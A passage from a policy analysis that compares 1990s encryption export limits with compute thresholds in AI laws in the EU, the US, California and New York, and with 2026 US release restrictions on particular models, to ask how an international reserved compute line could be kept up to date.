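| January 1997 | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, breaks a 40-bit message in three and a half hours | 56 bits, for companies that promise to develop "key recovery" |
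| June 1997 | Volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers break a 56-bit message in about three months | |
| July 1998 | A machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, breaks a 56-bit message in 56 hours | |
| September 1998 | | The White House announces that companies may export 56-bit products without key recovery, after one review |
| January 1999 | The same machine and a network of volunteers take 22 hours | |
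| January 2000 | | Any key length in retail products, after one review, except to embargoed countries |

Key recovery let the authorities obtain a copy of a customer's key, so foreign buyers had reason to prefer products without it.

At the speed of Goldberg's attack, searching the same fraction of the keys for a 56-bit message would have taken about 26 years. The foundation's machine did it in 56 hours 18 months later, and cost less than $250,000 to build. The comparison is rough because the two attacks were on different ciphers. By the time companies could export 56-bit products freely, the industry knew that a determined attacker could break them.

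The demonstrations made it difficult for officials to argue that the permitted products were secure enough for business. Software companies also complained that foreign rivals could sell stronger products. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended making 56-bit encryption easy to export. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, and a federal appeals court had ruled that the restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most, since they all favored looser controls.

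After raising the limit to 56 bits, the government mostly stopped using key length to restrict retail products. It still conducted a technical review of each product and restricted certain buyers. Member governments could similarly drop a reserved compute line if they concluded that compute no longer separated dangerous models from harmless ones. They would then inspect developers and their customers instead.

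Unless officials revised them, both export limits became more burdensome for businesses as computers got faster. Each year, a 40-bit key protected customers less, and a limit set in MTOPS covered more ordinary products. Companies therefore had a growing reason to seek changes, and they could pay lobbyists to press for them.

Companies that want larger training runs would put the same pressure on a fixed compute line for AI, just when the agency might need to lower the line to offset better methods. No exporter would lobby for a lower limit, and the computer and encryption limits give no example of a government lowering the number just to keep a rule as strict as before. These limits are therefore better evidence that an agency will face pressure to raise a line than that it will manage to lower one.

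### Compute figures in AI laws

A misplaced threshold in an AI law does less harm than a misplaced reserved line, because the legal threshold only triggers duties such as reporting and testing. That may be one reason legislators have not rushed to update these thresholds.

| Rule | Figure (FLOP) | Who can change it | Changed by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Secretary of Commerce | No, and the order no longer applies |
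| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No sign of a change |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | European Commission | Yes, from 10^22, but only between draft and final text |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature | No |

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above either of two compute thresholds. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before either threshold had changed. The export rule issued that month would have tied its threshold to the best open-weight model, but it was also dropped within the year.

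#### Europe's unused power

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission must amend the figure by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

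This procedure is faster than those in most treaties. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, permitted effective compute grows about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. But the procedure starts only when the Commission adopts an act, which it has been slow to do.

By July 2025, France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold in the EU AI Act to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, it listed the threshold review among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April, tens of models were about to cross the threshold, but the Commission still had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi,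 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Parliament and the Council amended other parts of the Act in July. In September, the published text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since.

The nine months between July 2025 and April 2026 were longer than the objection period, even with the extension. A deadline for proposing changes to a reserved line would therefore matter at least as much as a quick vote.

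Outside experts had advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The advice came in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele, Heim and a fourth author, which shares the title *Training Compute Thresholds* with Heim's earlier paper. The study acknowledges that better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but recommends doing so only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many older models. It recommends dealing with capable small models by other means, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

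This advice is sensible for an office with a limited number of inspectors, but it would be reckless for a reserved line. The study predicts that the threshold will rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. If methods also become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the effective compute outsiders could use would grow 11- to 14-fold a year, roughly as fast as with no limit.

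Article 51 could support a change in either direction. It mentions "algorithmic improvements" as a reason to amend the threshold, and on their own these suggest a lower number. It also requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which suggests a higher number as the best models get larger. A consortium's treaty would therefore have to specify whether the agency should hold permitted capability constant or keep it a set distance behind the frontier.

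The Commission can exempt individual models, which reduces some of the pressure to change the threshold. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end (European Commission's *General FAQ*).

Europe also provides the only clear example of a revised AI threshold. In a consultation draft of April 2025, the Commission suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model was "general-purpose" and that its provider therefore had basic documentation duties. The final guidelines, a few months later, used 10^23. The tenfold increase was quick because the figure was in non-binding guidance and no company yet had to comply with it. The change is therefore only weak evidence that the Commission could move a binding limit as easily.

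#### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that cheaper computing could bring more developers under the law. The California Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates to the definitions every year.

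Under the final law, the department can only make recommendations to the legislature (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If legislators acted on them that year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after the governor signed the original law. With a halving time of eight months, permitted effective compute would have grown about tenfold by then. That delay may be acceptable for a law about publishing safety plans, but not for a reserved line.

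New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10^26 figure and a second test based on how much a developer had spent on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments kept the compute figure but used revenue instead of spending to decide which companies were large enough to regulate. Lobbying over a threshold can therefore concentrate on the conditions around the number. For example, if a reserved line exempted small firms, redefining "small" could loosen it a great deal.

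Legislators have reasons to keep the power to update thresholds to themselves. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments sent to the state's advisers, lists three worries about giving that power to an agency: it might disrupt companies' plans with sudden changes, extend its own powers, or lack the necessary expertise. The comments suggest predictable reviews, access to outside experts, and a clause stating what the threshold is for and how far an update may go. These remedies would also suit a consortium.

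### Release limits without a published number

In 2026 the US government began to restrict particular models without announcing a threshold. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October, describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

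This approach avoids most of the delays in the other cases. Officials don't need to update a number, and they can respond to what a particular model does instead of how much compute it took. The Commerce Department acted within days, while the government took years to replace MTOPS.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside the government can tell where the limit is. Officials may be worried about models that score above 160 on Epoch AI's index, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did by a small margin, but a test of hacking ability or one alarming incident could have led to the same decisions. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company therefore can't know before training a model whether it will be able to sell it, and can't easily show that officials treated a competitor more leniently.

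These restrictions also apply only to release. Anthropic did not have to delete its models, and an order to withdraw a product doesn't by itself stop a company from training the next one. A reserved line is meant to prevent a model from being built, but this order came after the model had launched.

An international agency might still want a similar power for emergencies, such as when a model below the line turns out to be able to break into well-defended networks. Because many governments would have to enforce an emergency order, the agency would need to tell them which ability prompted it and how to test for it. Otherwise each government would have to guess which of its companies' models the order covered.
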